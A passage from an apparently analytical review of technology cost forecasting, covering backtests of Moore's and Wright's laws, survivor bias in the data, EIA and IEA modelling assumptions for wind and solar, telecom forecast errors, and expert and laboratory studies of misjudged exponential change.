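The errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts. The version with independent shocks underestimated the squared errors by about half, while the corrected version matched them well at nearly all horizons. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts had no statistically significant bias. Beyond that, costs tended to fall more slowly than the rule predicted, though there were far fewer data. Forecasts based on more years of past data were more accurate, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail.

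Technologies that improve faster also have larger shocks, so the rule is least precise for the fastest-improving ones, where planners most need help. A straight-line fit across the 53 technologies gives a K of about 0.10 for a technology whose drift is −0.10 and about 0.40 for one whose drift is −0.50. With 20 past years, a 10-year horizon and independent shocks, the standard error is a factor of 1.5 for the slower technology and nearly 5 for the faster one.

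Lafond and colleagues ran a similar test of Wright's law on 51 of the 53 technologies. They dropped DNA sequencing, which had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. In their version, the yearly change in log cost is a constant, ω, times the change in log cumulative production, plus a shock. If production grows at a steady rate, the error formula is exactly the same as for Moore's law.

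Wright's law and Moore's law performed almost equally well. Their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law was only slightly more accurate, mainly at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts, even though it had the large advantage of using the true figures for later production. For solar modules, Wright's law with steady growth in production gives a yearly change in log cost of −0.1209, and Moore's law gives −0.1213.

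One reason for the near tie is that cumulative production rises smoothly even when annual output varies, so it is hard to tell apart from the passage of time. However, Alberth (2008), whose work Lafond and colleagues discuss, found the experience curve vastly better than a time trend.

Applying Wright's law also requires an estimate of everything produced before the data begin. Lafond and colleagues infer this from the growth rate of production, which can give strange results when production grows slowly. Their estimate of ω for American milk implies that its cost falls by 83% with each doubling of cumulative production, compared with 23% for solar modules, but this difference is not evidence that dairy farmers learn faster than module makers.

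Way and colleagues report that the errors of about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, at horizons of up to 20 years, closely matched the predicted errors. They credit this backtest to earlier work on the method, so it should not count as further confirmation. They also applied Wright's law to four energy technologies, again using the actual later deployment as an input. For solar, wind and batteries, most outcomes fell within the 95% range. The forecasts were less accurate for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, because the record was short and costs had been volatile. The ranges were wide enough to reflect this, but ranges that wide are little help in planning a hydrogen plant.

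These four studies are not fully independent. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote all of them, and the large tests use largely the same data, most of it assembled at the Santa Fe Institute.

### Which technologies are in the data

That collection favours technologies that survived and improved. Many of its series come from published studies of experience curves, and researchers have little reason to publish a learning curve for a product that did not improve. Lafond and colleagues warn that the dataset probably has a strong sample bias. According to Way and colleagues, costs have stayed roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies, yet 53 of Farmer and Lafond's 66 showed significant improvement.

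Dropping the other 13 technologies added to the problem. Farmer and Lafond tested each full series for improvement, including the years that the backtest then "forecast". A technology that got cheaper for several years and then stalled would be more likely to fail the test and be dropped, and in such cases extrapolating the trend overstates later progress. The backtest therefore probably understates how often the rule is too optimistic, and it already showed some excess optimism beyond 11 years. Farmer and Lafond's results held when they removed half the technologies at random, but that check cannot detect this bias, because all the technologies they were sampling from had passed the test.

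Only four of the ten energy technologies among the 66 series passed: solar modules, concentrating solar power, wind turbines and geothermal electricity. The exclusions removed nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines, gas-fired power plants and Brazilian ethanol. Ethanol costs fell by about 5% a year on average, but too unevenly to pass.

The remaining technologies also poorly represent the fastest-changing ones. Of the 53, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Only five technologies improved by more than 15% a year: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing.

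Long series also produce far more forecasts than short ones. The milk series covers 79 years, which implies 1,270 forecasts, a fifth of the 6,391. At a horizon of 20 years, only nine technologies contribute, and milk supplies 54 of the 121 forecasts. Farmer and Lafond report that giving each technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. That is reassuring for the shorter horizons, but the 20-year results still come from only nine technologies.

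### Could solar forecasters have done better?

Survivor bias is a weaker objection for solar power than for technologies in general, because a forecaster in 2010 could already see that solar was improving. Module prices had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. With 30 years of data and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.15, that average fall is more than two and a half times its standard error, even after correcting for correlation between shocks.

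From a cost of 100 in 2010, extending this trend for ten years gives 37 in 2020. The actual cost was 20, and the 2,905 projections that Way and colleagues examined averaged 77. The trend's log error would have been about 0.6, less than half the projections' 1.36. This comparison assumes that whole systems followed the trend for modules. It also slightly favors the trend forecast, because the estimates of drift and volatility use data up to 2013.

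Under the corrected model, on the same assumptions, there was about a one in six chance that costs would fall by less than 2.6% a year, the projections' average, so a modeller who chose that figure was being cautious, but not absurdly so. The chance of a fall of less than 6% a year was about 30%, and all 2,905 projections were in that range. Even if each projection was defensible alone, the set as a whole is hard to defend, because it left out faster falls, which had about a 70% chance.

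Forecasts made in advance are better evidence than backtests, because nobody can adjust the rule after seeing the outcome. Way and colleagues cite a forecast of 2020 solar costs, published in 2010 and based on Wright's law, that was far more accurate than any projection made at the time by the IEA or with integrated assessment models. Farmer and Lafond's forecast has also been fairly accurate so far. On their trend, module prices fall from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 30 cents in 2023, in 2013 dollars. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at 26 cents in 2020 dollars, which is slightly lower in 2013 dollars. But both forecasts are for solar power, the best-known success for this kind of rule, so they are weak evidence of how well it would work for other technologies.

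An agency using Wright's law would have had to rely on its own forecast of production. The IEA's 2010 projection of solar capacity in 2017 was too low by a factor of 4.7. Using Lafond and colleagues' estimate for solar modules, and treating capacity as a stand-in for cumulative production, this error alone would make the forecast cost too high by a factor of

4.7^0.38 = 1.8

even if Wright's law held exactly. The agency could have avoided this with Moore's law, which needs only past costs. But Moore's law has a hidden assumption about production too. If costs fall because factories gain experience, a steady fall continues only as long as production keeps growing at about its old pace.

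Forecasts can also fail when a technology changes suddenly. The backtests include several breaks in trend, and Farmer and Lafond conclude that such breaks are not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is true on average, but a single forecast can still miss badly, because the forecaster also estimates volatility from the past. If the record before a break was calm, the range of forecasts will be too narrow. The log error of 5.0 for sequencing after 2007 would have been an ordinary two-standard-error miss only if yearly shocks had been about 0.9.

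The backtests therefore support a limited criticism of institutions. For a technology with decades of steady improvement, a forecaster who departs from the trend should have a reason, and should still treat the trend as a likely outcome. The criticism is weaker for a young technology, or one whose costs have moved erratically, because extrapolating the trend gives a range so wide that most forecasts fall within it.

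### When reasonable models disagree

A forecaster who accepts the trend still has to decide which cost to extend. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of solar and wind power into parts and forecast each one separately. Wind turbine prices have fallen by about 4% a year, but some other costs, such as installation, have not fallen. These make up a growing share of the total, so the total falls more slowly over time. They forecast that wind electricity will cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, approaching a floor of about $35. A simple experience curve fitted to the total cost has no floor, so the gap between the two forecasts grows over time.

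Past data give only weak guidance on which method to use. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared the separate forecasts with simpler forecasts of the total cost and found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. In simulations, separate forecasts did better for wind, where the parts of the cost have behaved differently, but made little difference for solar, where both parts have fallen at similar rates. However, the simulations assumed that these patterns would continue, which is uncertain.

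For solar, the main choice is between the two laws, whose forecasts diverge once growth slows. If solar and wind kept growing at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so growth must slow before then. Even so, Baumgärtner and Farmer consider the gap between the two forecasts for 2050 small compared with the uncertainty of either.

A national planner also faces uncertainties that the global trend does not cover. Costs differ between countries by about a factor of ten. Differences in the cost of capital account for about a quarter of this variation for solar and 40% for wind, but the forecasts hold interest rates at their current levels.

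*The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) shows that the choice of model matters much more for electrolysers. The two competing types are alkaline electrolysers, which use a liquid electrolyte and cheap metals such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) electrolysers, which need platinum and iridium. A forecaster can assume that experience with either type lowers the cost of both, or that each has its own learning curve. Both assumptions are defensible, since the two types do the same job but have different materials, factories and suppliers.

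Atouife and Jenkins ask how much buyers would have to spend on PEM stacks, the core of the machine, to bring the PEM price from 600 to 300 dollars per kilowatt. They also ask how much buyers would have to spend on stacks of both types to reach that price if learning is shared. They assume a 20% learning rate in both cases.

| Assumption | Starting capacity | Spending to reach $300 | Spending to reach $100 |
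|---|---|---|---|
| Both types share one curve | About 24 GW | About $60 billion | Over $890 billion |
| PEM has its own curve | About 1 GW | About $3 billion | About $41 billion |

The twentyfold gap comes almost entirely from the starting capacity. At a 20% learning rate, the cost halves when cumulative capacity grows 8.6-fold, or 3.1 doublings. Starting from 1 GW, that takes less than 8 GW of new electrolysers. Starting from 24 GW, nearly all of it alkaline equipment that the chemical industry already uses, it takes more than 180 GW. By 2024, developers had announced 520 GW of electrolysis projects worldwide but had made final investment decisions on only 20 GW.

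The choice between shared and separate learning curves can even change which technology is forecast to be cheaper. In Atouife and Jenkins's scenarios, PEM electrolyser stacks remain more expensive than Western alkaline ones if the two types share a learning curve, but eventually become cheaper if each has its own. A government that used a single model to decide which type to subsidise might base its choice on the model's structure rather than on evidence about electrolysers.

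The stack is also less than half the cost of a project. The rest is supporting equipment, engineering and construction, where builders may learn from projects all over the world or only from those in their own region. For the United States, assuming one rather than the other changes the projected cost in 2030 by about 215 dollars per kilowatt. Together with the choice of stack model, this assumption can change the projected cost of hydrogen by about 75 cents per kilogram for a plant that runs half the time. Hydrogen made from natural gas costs only about a dollar per kilogram in the United States.

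These scenarios are not forecasts, and their equal split of new capacity between Western and Chinese electrolysers of both types is deliberately artificial. Atouife and Jenkins did not test which model structure would have predicted past costs best, and such a test would have little statistical power because only about 1 GW of PEM electrolysers has been built. They recommend running several models and checking whether a plan works under all of them. An agency that publishes only one of these figures could be wrong by a factor of twenty about the cost of reaching a target, even if its learning rate is exactly right.

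## Inspections of the models and their assumptions

Researchers with access to a forecasting model can change one assumption, rerun the model and see how much the forecast changes. Much of the best-documented work of this kind concerns wind power in the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), the model used to produce EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook*. The telecom forecasts of the 1990s came mostly from private firms, so explanations of their errors rely more on forecasters' accounts of the market.

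### A loop between cost and deployment

Suppose a new kind of power plant costs 95 and its established rival costs 100. The world has 10 GW of the new plant. Buyers add 10 GW a year when the new plant is cheaper, and otherwise only the 1 GW a year that government quotas require. The learning rate is 20%. After five years capacity is 60 GW, or 2.6 doublings, so the cost has fallen to 95 × 0.8^2.6, or 53.

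Now suppose a modeller gets everything right except the starting cost, taking a figure of 120 from an old survey. In the model the new plant is more expensive than its rival, so buyers add only 1 GW a year. After five years, total capacity is 15 GW and the cost is 105, still above the rival's 100. The error in the cost has grown from 26% to 97%. The high cost and low deployment each seem to explain the other, so a reader can't detect the mistake from the projection alone.

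The table shows what other faults would do in the same invented market, taken one at a time.

| Fault in the model | Capacity after five years | Cost after five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 GW | 53 |
| Outdated starting cost of 120 | 15 GW | 105 |
| Deployment limit of 2 GW a year | 20 GW | 76 |
| Floor cost of 80 | 60 GW | 80 |
| Cost set outside the model, falling 2% a year | 60 GW | 86 |

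The last two faults leave deployment unchanged only because the plant is already cheaper than its rival. If the plant's cost had to fall to 70 to win a second market, a model with a cost floor of 80 would never project any deployment there.

The loop can also produce overestimates. If the plant cost 120 and the modeller assumed 95, the model would project 60 GW after five years when only 15 existed.

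EIA's modellers warned in *Issues in Midterm Analysis and Forecasting 1999* (1999) that overstating the cost of a new technology's first units could prevent the initial purchases, and with them all the later learning and investment. They moved some wind capacity into cheaper categories to compensate.

### Limits on wind power in NEMS

NEMS selects power plants mainly by their total cost over 30 years. For the 1999 outlook, EIA divided the country's wind resources into five groups, each with its own capital cost.

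| Capital cost | Wind resources |
|---|---|
| Base cost | 27.7 GW |
| 20% above base | 40.5 GW |
| 50% above base | 80.6 GW |
| Double | 87.7 GW |
| Triple | 2,223.2 GW |

Nine-tenths of the wind was in the most expensive group, which EIA considered out of economic reach until after 2020 "under any normal circumstances".

EIA had good evidence that wind farms cost more than their backers expected. Ice, lightning, crowded transmission lines and local opposition had raised costs. A 1997 study by the Department of Energy and the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for utilities, implied that new wind farms would cost less than $900 per kilowatt by 1999. EIA knew of none below $1,000, and the recent projects it listed had cost $1,176 to $1,450.

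The sizes of the groups had much weaker support. EIA based them on studies of Minnesota, California and the Northwest. It applied the Californian pattern to most other regions with little wind and the Northwestern pattern to those with a lot. It had no cost information for part of California's capacity, so it divided that part equally among four groups. EIA called the lack of basic data the most serious problem with the method.

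NEMS also raised costs when manufacturers had to expand quickly and limited how much intermittent power the grid could take. Osborn, Wood, Koomey and colleagues, based mainly at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tested these limits in *A sensitivity analysis of the treatment of wind energy* (2001). With carbon permits at $100 a ton, the unaltered model projected 15 GW of wind in 2020. Removing all the limits they examined raised the figure to 168 GW, and also letting regions send each other electricity raised it to 214 GW.

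The researchers did not consider the higher figures reasonable projections. They also removed the limits together in these runs, so the totals do not show which limit mattered most. Koomey later recalled that the team had found three levels of "arbitrary" limits that held back wind even with high carbon taxes. "Arbitrary" fairly describes how EIA set the size of the limits, but the limits represented real costs.

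Without a carbon price, the limits made little difference. EIA's main case had only 3.6 GW of wind in 2020, far less than the 27.7 GW available at the base cost, so the limits cannot explain why the main projection was so low. This comparison is not an independent check on the limits, however, because EIA had assumed from the start that each region's cheapest wind would be enough for the main case.

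The limits harmed the analysis of climate policy because they made the model understate how much wind power a carbon price would bring. In EIA's study of the Kyoto climate treaty, a case with deep emissions cuts had a projected 51.4 GW of wind capacity in 2020, and EIA described it as extreme. The United States never ratified the treaty, yet it had 66 GW by 2014.

*Potential for Renewable Energy Development* (Osborn, LaCommare and colleagues, 2001) repeated the exercise with the 2001 outlook's model, which capped intermittent power at 10% of each region's generation.

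| Change to the model | Extra renewable capacity in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Cap raised to 50%, wind tax credit extended by five years | 0.5 GW |
| The same, with lower technology costs from the 1997 study | 50.5 GW |
| The same again, with cheaper wind from a $40 million research budget | 62.9 GW |
| Natural gas price doubled by 2020, cap unchanged | 1.7 GW |

Almost all of the 0.5 GW came from the longer tax credit, so the cap was not a constraint at EIA's costs. Lower costs had a far larger effect. When the researchers adjusted the model to match 1997 wind costs more closely, a change of a few tenths of a cent per kilowatt-hour roughly doubled wind capacity. A model that selects the cheapest plant can be this sensitive when two options cost nearly the same.

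The 50.5 GW figure was not necessarily a better forecast than EIA's. It relied on the 1997 study that EIA had already found too optimistic about wind. The Department of Energy's renewable energy office helped produce that study and also paid for this one. The low-cost runs also used the higher cap, so they do not show how much wind the old cap would have blocked once costs fell.

### Why modellers add limits and floors

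Limits can keep a model from choosing an unrealistic plan. In many integrated assessment models, buying more of a technology lowers its cost, and the model sets purchases for every year at once, fully accounting for their effect on later costs. The cheapest plan may then be to buy a huge amount immediately. In the invented market, building 310 GW at once would double capacity five times and cut the cost from 95 to 31. A model without limits could choose this plan even if no factory could supply the plants.

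Way and colleagues accept that deployment probably has some speed limit, but they object that nobody knows what it is, so modellers make ad hoc choices that strongly affect the results. DeCarolis (2004) complained in a doctoral thesis that models covering a century undervalue wind for this reason, but also pointed out that wind's intermittency adds costs that the usual averages leave out. A cap on wind's share represents those costs crudely, because it has no effect until wind reaches the cap and then stops all further growth.

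Floor costs are harder to justify. Way and colleagues compared the floor costs that modellers had reported for solar power systems between 1997 and 2020 with actual costs, which had repeatedly fallen below them. They know of no empirical evidence for floor costs and don't use them in their own forecasts.

If costs fall below a model's floor, the modeller set the floor too high, but costs may still have a lower limit. Baumgärtner and Farmer's wind forecast also has a floor, but they derived it from data on each part of the cost, so it will change if the data do, whereas a floor entered as a fixed number changes only when somebody edits it.

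A deployment limit can only lower projected growth, and a cost floor can only raise projected cost. Adding either to a model that was accurate on average will therefore make it too pessimistic about the technology. Adding one to a model that was too optimistic could improve the forecast. For solar power, the record suggests that modellers made both much too strict.

### Old costs and costs set from outside

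Outdated cost inputs cause the largest errors for technologies that improve fast. Solar costs fell by 15% a year in the 2010s, and at that rate a three-year-old figure is 63% too high. For a technology whose cost falls by 2% a year, the same delay causes an error of only 6%. An agency that is equally slow to update all its inputs will therefore greatly overestimate the cost of solar panels while being roughly right about coal plants, even if it has no preference between them.

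The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the renewable costs EIA used often lagged the market by a few years. A cost study for EIA put the cost of a 20-megawatt solar plant 67% below the figure in the agency's 2013 study, and onshore wind about 25% below, so a forecast still using the 2013 solar figure would have started with about three times the newer cost. Synapse Energy's *AEO 2016 Doubles Renewables but Falls Far Short of Long-Term Emissions Goals* reports that EIA's base cost for solar fell by only 24% between the 2015 and 2016 outlooks, so the agency had probably corrected part of the gap already.

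Some modellers avoid the feedback between deployment and costs by setting the whole cost path in advance. A fixed path need not be pessimistic. Moore's law also ignores deployment, and in backtests it forecast about as well as Wright's law. Osborn and colleagues switched off learning for renewables and supplied the costs themselves in their low-cost runs, which produced by far the most wind power.

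In a policy study that uses such a model, a subsidy that doubles deployment will have no effect on cost, so its benefits will look too small. If the preset costs fall too fast, the error goes the other way, and the model includes cheap plants before anyone has gained the experience needed to build them at that cost.

### Flat solar additions and falling costs

Koomey found a contradiction in the IEA's projections without needing to inspect its model. The IEA projected flat solar additions, which are hard to reconcile with the cost reductions those additions would bring.

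Koomey inferred from the gaps between the IEA's scenarios that the agency treated policy as the main, and perhaps only, driver of solar growth. In the 2017 outlook, yearly additions by 2040 were almost twice as high in the New Policies Scenario as in the Current Policies Scenario. But if policy had produced a decade of rapid growth, it was unclear why keeping the same policies should stop that growth at once.

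Whether cheaper panels lead to more installations depends on the kind of policy. If governments order a fixed number of gigawatts each year, annual additions will stay flat however cheap panels become. China's solar targets, which the IEA cited in its defence, were of roughly this kind. Under a fixed payment per kilowatt-hour, falling costs make more projects profitable, so additions should rise. The falling value of midday power could offset some of that increase, but to keep additions flat it would have to offset two decades of cost reductions almost exactly.

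Koomey suspected that the IEA's model contained hidden limits on renewables like those in NEMS, but found it unclear why they would take effect as soon as a scenario began. Koomey inferred this from the published results, and the same flat line could come from quotas, from costs that buyers in the model do not respond to, or from a modeller's judgement that growth had gone far enough.

### Laws that stay fixed

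EIA assumes that current laws stay in place. Its model leaves out proposed laws, and even enacted laws that still lack the necessary funds or regulations (EIA 2017).

Two EIA projections made four months apart come close to an experiment on the effect of a change in law. In December 2008, EIA projected 44 GW of wind capacity by 2014. In February 2009, Congress passed an economic stimulus law that extended the wind tax credits, and in April EIA raised its projection to 66 GW, which EIA (2016) reports was also the actual figure. Because the projections were so close together, the new law probably accounts for most of the difference. EIA argues that its rule of assuming current law gives legislators a baseline for judging what a change in the law would do, and the December projection provided that baseline here.

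Assuming that policy will stay fixed leads to underestimates when governments renew or strengthen support, as Congress often did for wind and solar, and to overestimates when they withdraw it. EIA's main case for 2016 included the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule to cut emissions from power plants, but the plan never took effect. EIA had recognised this risk and published a second case without the plan.

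The policy rule explains EIA's errors for wind better than its errors for solar. EIA acknowledged that it, like many others, had not anticipated the sharp fall in solar costs, but maintained that its past performance gave little support to the charge that it consistently projected too low. That is hard to accept for solar, given the agency's long run of low projections.

### Telecom methods

Kelly explained the low subscriber forecasts by describing how the market had behaved, but did not test the forecasters' models. The causes Kelly gives are therefore plausible but not demonstrated.

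Growth in mobile phones slowed and then surged again from early 1993, so it did not follow a single S-curve. Kelly found this double peak in virtually every country, though the causes differed. New Zealand moved to digital networks, Hong Kong overcame a shortage of capacity, the Philippines licensed new operators, and Japanese companies began selling to households. A forecaster who fitted an S-curve during the lull would have mistaken the slowdown for approaching saturation and set the ceiling far too low.

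Kelly called the double peak one of the main reasons why forecasts only two years old were already hopelessly out of date. That explanation fits the 1991 and 1992 forecasts well, but it is a weaker excuse for the 1995 forecasts, because the second surge had been under way for two years by then.

Competition between technical standards can make forecasts too high or too low. Mobile phones took off in Italy and Germany only after both countries dropped their home-grown standards, which had sold too poorly abroad for manufacturers to get the savings of large-scale production. Telepoint, a cordless phone service, succeeded in Hong Kong and Singapore but failed in Britain. Kelly advised studying what consumers wanted instead of assuming that the technically best standard would win.

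Substitution between mobile and fixed phones was equally hard to model. In the Nordic countries, yearly additions of fixed lines fell from 378,000 in 1988 to 125,000 in 1992, while new mobile subscribers rose from 161,000 a year to 249,000. Kelly saw a marked substitution effect, but the rise in mobile additions was only about a third as large as the fall in fixed-line additions, so other causes probably contributed. A model fitted to those years would have treated every new mobile customer as a loss to the fixed network, but after 1992 fixed and mobile grew together.

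The later overestimates of mobile data need a different explanation, and compounding is part of it. If traffic grows by 40% a year and a forecaster assumes 50%, the forecast is 41% too high after five years and 99% too high after ten. Errors also compound when forecasters multiply several inputs. If the number of users, the hours each spends online and the data used per hour are all 20% too high, the traffic estimate is 73% too high.

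Compounding magnifies both high and low guesses about growth, so it does not favour overestimates by itself, but averaging the resulting forecasts does. Suppose traffic grows 40% a year and two forecasts assume 50% and 30%, each off by 10 percentage points. After ten years they give 1.99 and 0.48 times the actual traffic, and their average is 1.24 times the actual figure. The FCC averaged three outside forecasts, but it looked only about five years ahead. Over five years the same calculation gives an excess of 5%, so averaging explains little of the FCC's error.

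A high figure can also last because people repeat it without its caveats. Mehta and Musey give an example from American copyright policy, the claim that piracy and counterfeiting had eliminated 750,000 jobs. The number was originally the top of a broad range, but people dropped the words "up to" and many, including some at government agencies, repeated it over nearly 25 years. Mehta and Musey find similar habits in spectrum policy, though forecasters there update their figures regularly. If officials keep only the top of each range, their plans will be too large even when the original estimates were reasonable.

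### What EIA changed

EIA's March 2016 review of its work on renewables, *Wind and Solar Data Projections from the U.S. Energy Information Administration*, set out to address complaints that the agency undercounted existing wind and solar, consistently projected too little growth and used outdated costs.

EIA had already begun to fix the undercounting. Its monthly statistics had included only solar plants of at least one megawatt, but from November 2015 they also covered small systems, such as rooftop solar. The annual outlook had included these systems for years, so the change improved the published data more than the projections.

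The cost changes directly affected the projections. EIA hired an outside consultant to update its estimates and discussed them with industry and other outside experts. *AEO Renewables Working Group Meeting February 9 2016* (2016), by Synapse Energy, a consultancy that followed the talks, describes how the wind figures changed. EIA dropped the consultant's regional adjustments, which were based on labour costs, and used the cost of recently built projects instead. This gave an average of $1,770 per kilowatt, ranging from $1,654 in Texas to $2,021 in California. EIA also raised its assumptions about turbine output by about 3%.

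EIA still raised the assumed cost of any type of plant whose construction sped up sharply in a single year, and still assumed in its 2016 outlook that tax credits would expire on schedule. CleanTechnica (2016), a news site that favours renewables and had criticised the agency, complained that the introduction to EIA's review did not identify the core faults in the agency's earlier work, making it hard to know whether to trust the new projections.

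Accuracy improved, starting with the solar projections in the 2016 outlook. But that outlook was also the first to include the extension of the wind and solar tax credits that Congress passed in December 2015, so better inputs may not explain most of the improvement. EIA also cut its projected cost of natural gas by 22%, which should have lowered its projections for renewables. Running the 2016 model with the old costs would help separate these effects. EIA itself expected policy to influence growth over the next decade more than technology costs would.

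### Faults left in place

An inspection can identify a doubtful assumption and measure its effect, but it cannot show why modellers kept it, because the equation is the same whatever their reason. The higher charge for rapid construction was in NEMS in 1999 and was still there in 2016. EIA justified it by citing limits on factories, site assessment and construction expertise. Its modellers may have been right, at least for sudden jumps in demand. They may also have lacked the data to replace the rule, wanted successive outlooks to be comparable, or seen little to gain from changing it.

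## Expert surveys and experiments on judging exponential change

If modellers keep a pessimistic assumption because it looks right to them, experts should show the same pessimism when they give estimates without a model. Researchers collect these estimates through expert elicitation, a structured survey in which specialists give a range of outcomes as well as a best guess. Psychologists have also tested how well people extend a fast-growing series by eye. Participants in both kinds of study tend to expect too little change, but few were agency forecasters doing their normal work.

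### Experts compared with simple rules

Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, studied six energy technologies for which they had both past expert estimates and actual costs. They also used Moore's law and Wright's law to make forecasts starting from various past years, then compared all the forecasts with 2019 costs. They checked whether the actual cost fell inside each forecast's range and how close it was to the forecast's median.

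The rules' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer to it. But the rules also underestimated progress in almost all the technologies, so human judgement cannot be the whole cause of the pessimism. According to Meng and colleagues, the likely reason is that policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results are not independent, because one shift affected them all. Compared with the rules, the experts gave narrower ranges and were somewhat more pessimistic.

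The test also had to leave out technologies with no cost record, where planners most need experts. Expert opinion is often the only source of information on an emerging technology, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. But experts have done especially badly at estimating the costs of new technologies directly, as *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports.

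Sievert and colleagues tried an alternative in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then used the answers to choose from the learning rates of existing technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83 to 100%. The result is promising, but the actual costs were already known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

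Meng and colleagues also compared the experts' forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies with those produced by the rules. The rules gave lower costs than the experts for the more modular technologies, those built from many small identical units, and higher costs for the less modular ones. If the rules prove right, the experts are too pessimistic about mass-produced equipment and too optimistic about large construction projects. The IEA made both errors, the first with solar panels and the second with nuclear power.

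### Two surveys of wind experts

For *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs*, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 specialists in 2015 about the levelized cost of wind power, which is a project's lifetime cost per unit of electricity. Each expert gave a median estimate, a low estimate that costs had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high estimate that they had a 10% chance of exceeding. Berkeley Lab reported that the median estimates implied cost reductions of 24 to 30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind power.

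Onshore wind costs fell by 28 to 36% between 2014 and 2019, about as much in five years as experts had expected in sixteen. Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, report that this drop was well beyond even the typical expert's low estimate. Offshore costs fell by 28 to 49%, also beyond the low estimate.

A single outcome beyond a 10% limit is weak evidence that a range was too narrow, since it should happen one time in ten. The offshore miss adds little evidence, because onshore and offshore projects share suppliers and borrow in the same markets. The experts had also been told to ignore changes in interest rates and the price of materials such as steel, and both then fell, which partly excuses their error. But for onshore wind, adjusting for these falls narrows the gap by only about 5% of the cost.

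The experts predicted turbine size, which they considered the main source of savings, much more accurately than cost. Turbines still grew faster than they expected. By 2019, 31% of the way through the forecast period, typical turbine capacity had grown by 44 to 48% of the increase they expected by 2030. Wiser and colleagues suggest that the experts may have underestimated the pressure on prices from auctions, in which developers compete to supply power.

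Extrapolating the historical trend would also have underestimated how fast onshore wind costs fell. Costs had historically fallen by 10 to 20% with each doubling of capacity, and the experts' median estimates were in line with that, but from 2014 to 2019 costs fell by 35 to 46% per doubling. For offshore wind, the experts were probably more accurate than extrapolation would have been. Some studies showed costs rising substantially from 2000 to 2014, so extending that trend would have meant predicting further increases. The experts correctly predicted a fall but underestimated its speed.

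In 2020, Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts, who expected costs in 2050 to be 43 to 54% lower than the 2015 group had, because they started from the new, lower costs. But like the IEA with solar power, they expected roughly the same percentage fall from their starting point as the 2015 group had.

This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number already in mind. The 2015 survey may have encouraged it by supplying a default figure for the current cost, which experts could change. In 2020 the researchers made everyone supply their own figure. The expected percentage falls hardly changed, so the default probably wasn't the main reason they were so small.

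Keeping the old rate was also defensible. For onshore wind, the 2020 estimates imply a learning rate of about 13%, which is within the historical range. An expert who instead extrapolated from the previous five years would have risked projecting a rapid fall in costs just as it ended, as a sequencing planner could have done in 2012.

The more accurate experts in 2015 gave lower cost estimates and wider ranges. Lower estimates are almost certain to be more accurate when nearly everyone's are too high, but the wider ranges suggest that admitting more uncertainty helped. Accuracy was not statistically related to the type of organisation an expert worked for.

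### Extending a series by eye

Laboratory experiments remove most of the difficulties that wind experts face, such as predicting auctions and interest rates. Wagenaar and Sagaria introduced the standard task in *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975). They showed people five numbers from a growing series, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked them to extend it by intuition.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the answers with a formula. If the series really grows by a factor of e^b each year, people extend it as if the factor were

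α × e^(βb)

where β is the share of the true growth rate that they take into account and α is a general willingness to give large numbers. A perfect answer has both equal to 1. For most of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, β was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph.

The series above reaches 22,026 five years after it reaches 148. With α set to 1, a β of 0.20 gives 403 and a β of 0.04 gives 181.

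Seeing more data points did not help people extrapolate exponential growth. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), showed 128 students the same growth as three, five or seven numbers. For the series from 3 to 148, where the correct answer was about 8,100, their fitted formula gives typical answers of about 780 with three numbers, 440 with five and 320 with seven. The researchers think people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which shrink when there are more numbers in between. If an agency's staff judged by eye, they could therefore get a weaker impression of the same growth from monthly figures than from yearly ones.

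Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked people to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7%. Because people were estimating past cases, doubts about whether growth would continue cannot explain the error.

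Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people with scatterplots. Participants extended straight trends accurately but underestimated exponential ones when the data were noisy, as real cost data usually are. Those who knew more mathematics made smaller errors.

### Falling costs are easier to judge

These experiments used rising series, but cost forecasters work with falling ones. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students falling series and asked some of them for the value five years later. For the median student, β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter gave essentially correct answers. One reason is that most of the drop in a falling series comes early, and the answer has to lie between the last number and zero. Graphs of falling series also helped, but less.

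This makes the laboratory bias a poor explanation for the solar cost projections. Solar costs fell by 15% a year in the 2010s, so a cost of 100 would be 44 after five years. The median student's fitted values for the series that began near 1,000 (α = 0.92, β = 0.54) give 43. Even the less accurate student at the third quartile would have said about 58. The average rate in the 2,905 projections gives 88. Someone who believed that the trend would continue would have done far better by unaided intuition than the modelling teams did. The students did not have to decide whether the trend would continue, because the question told them to assume that nothing would stop it.

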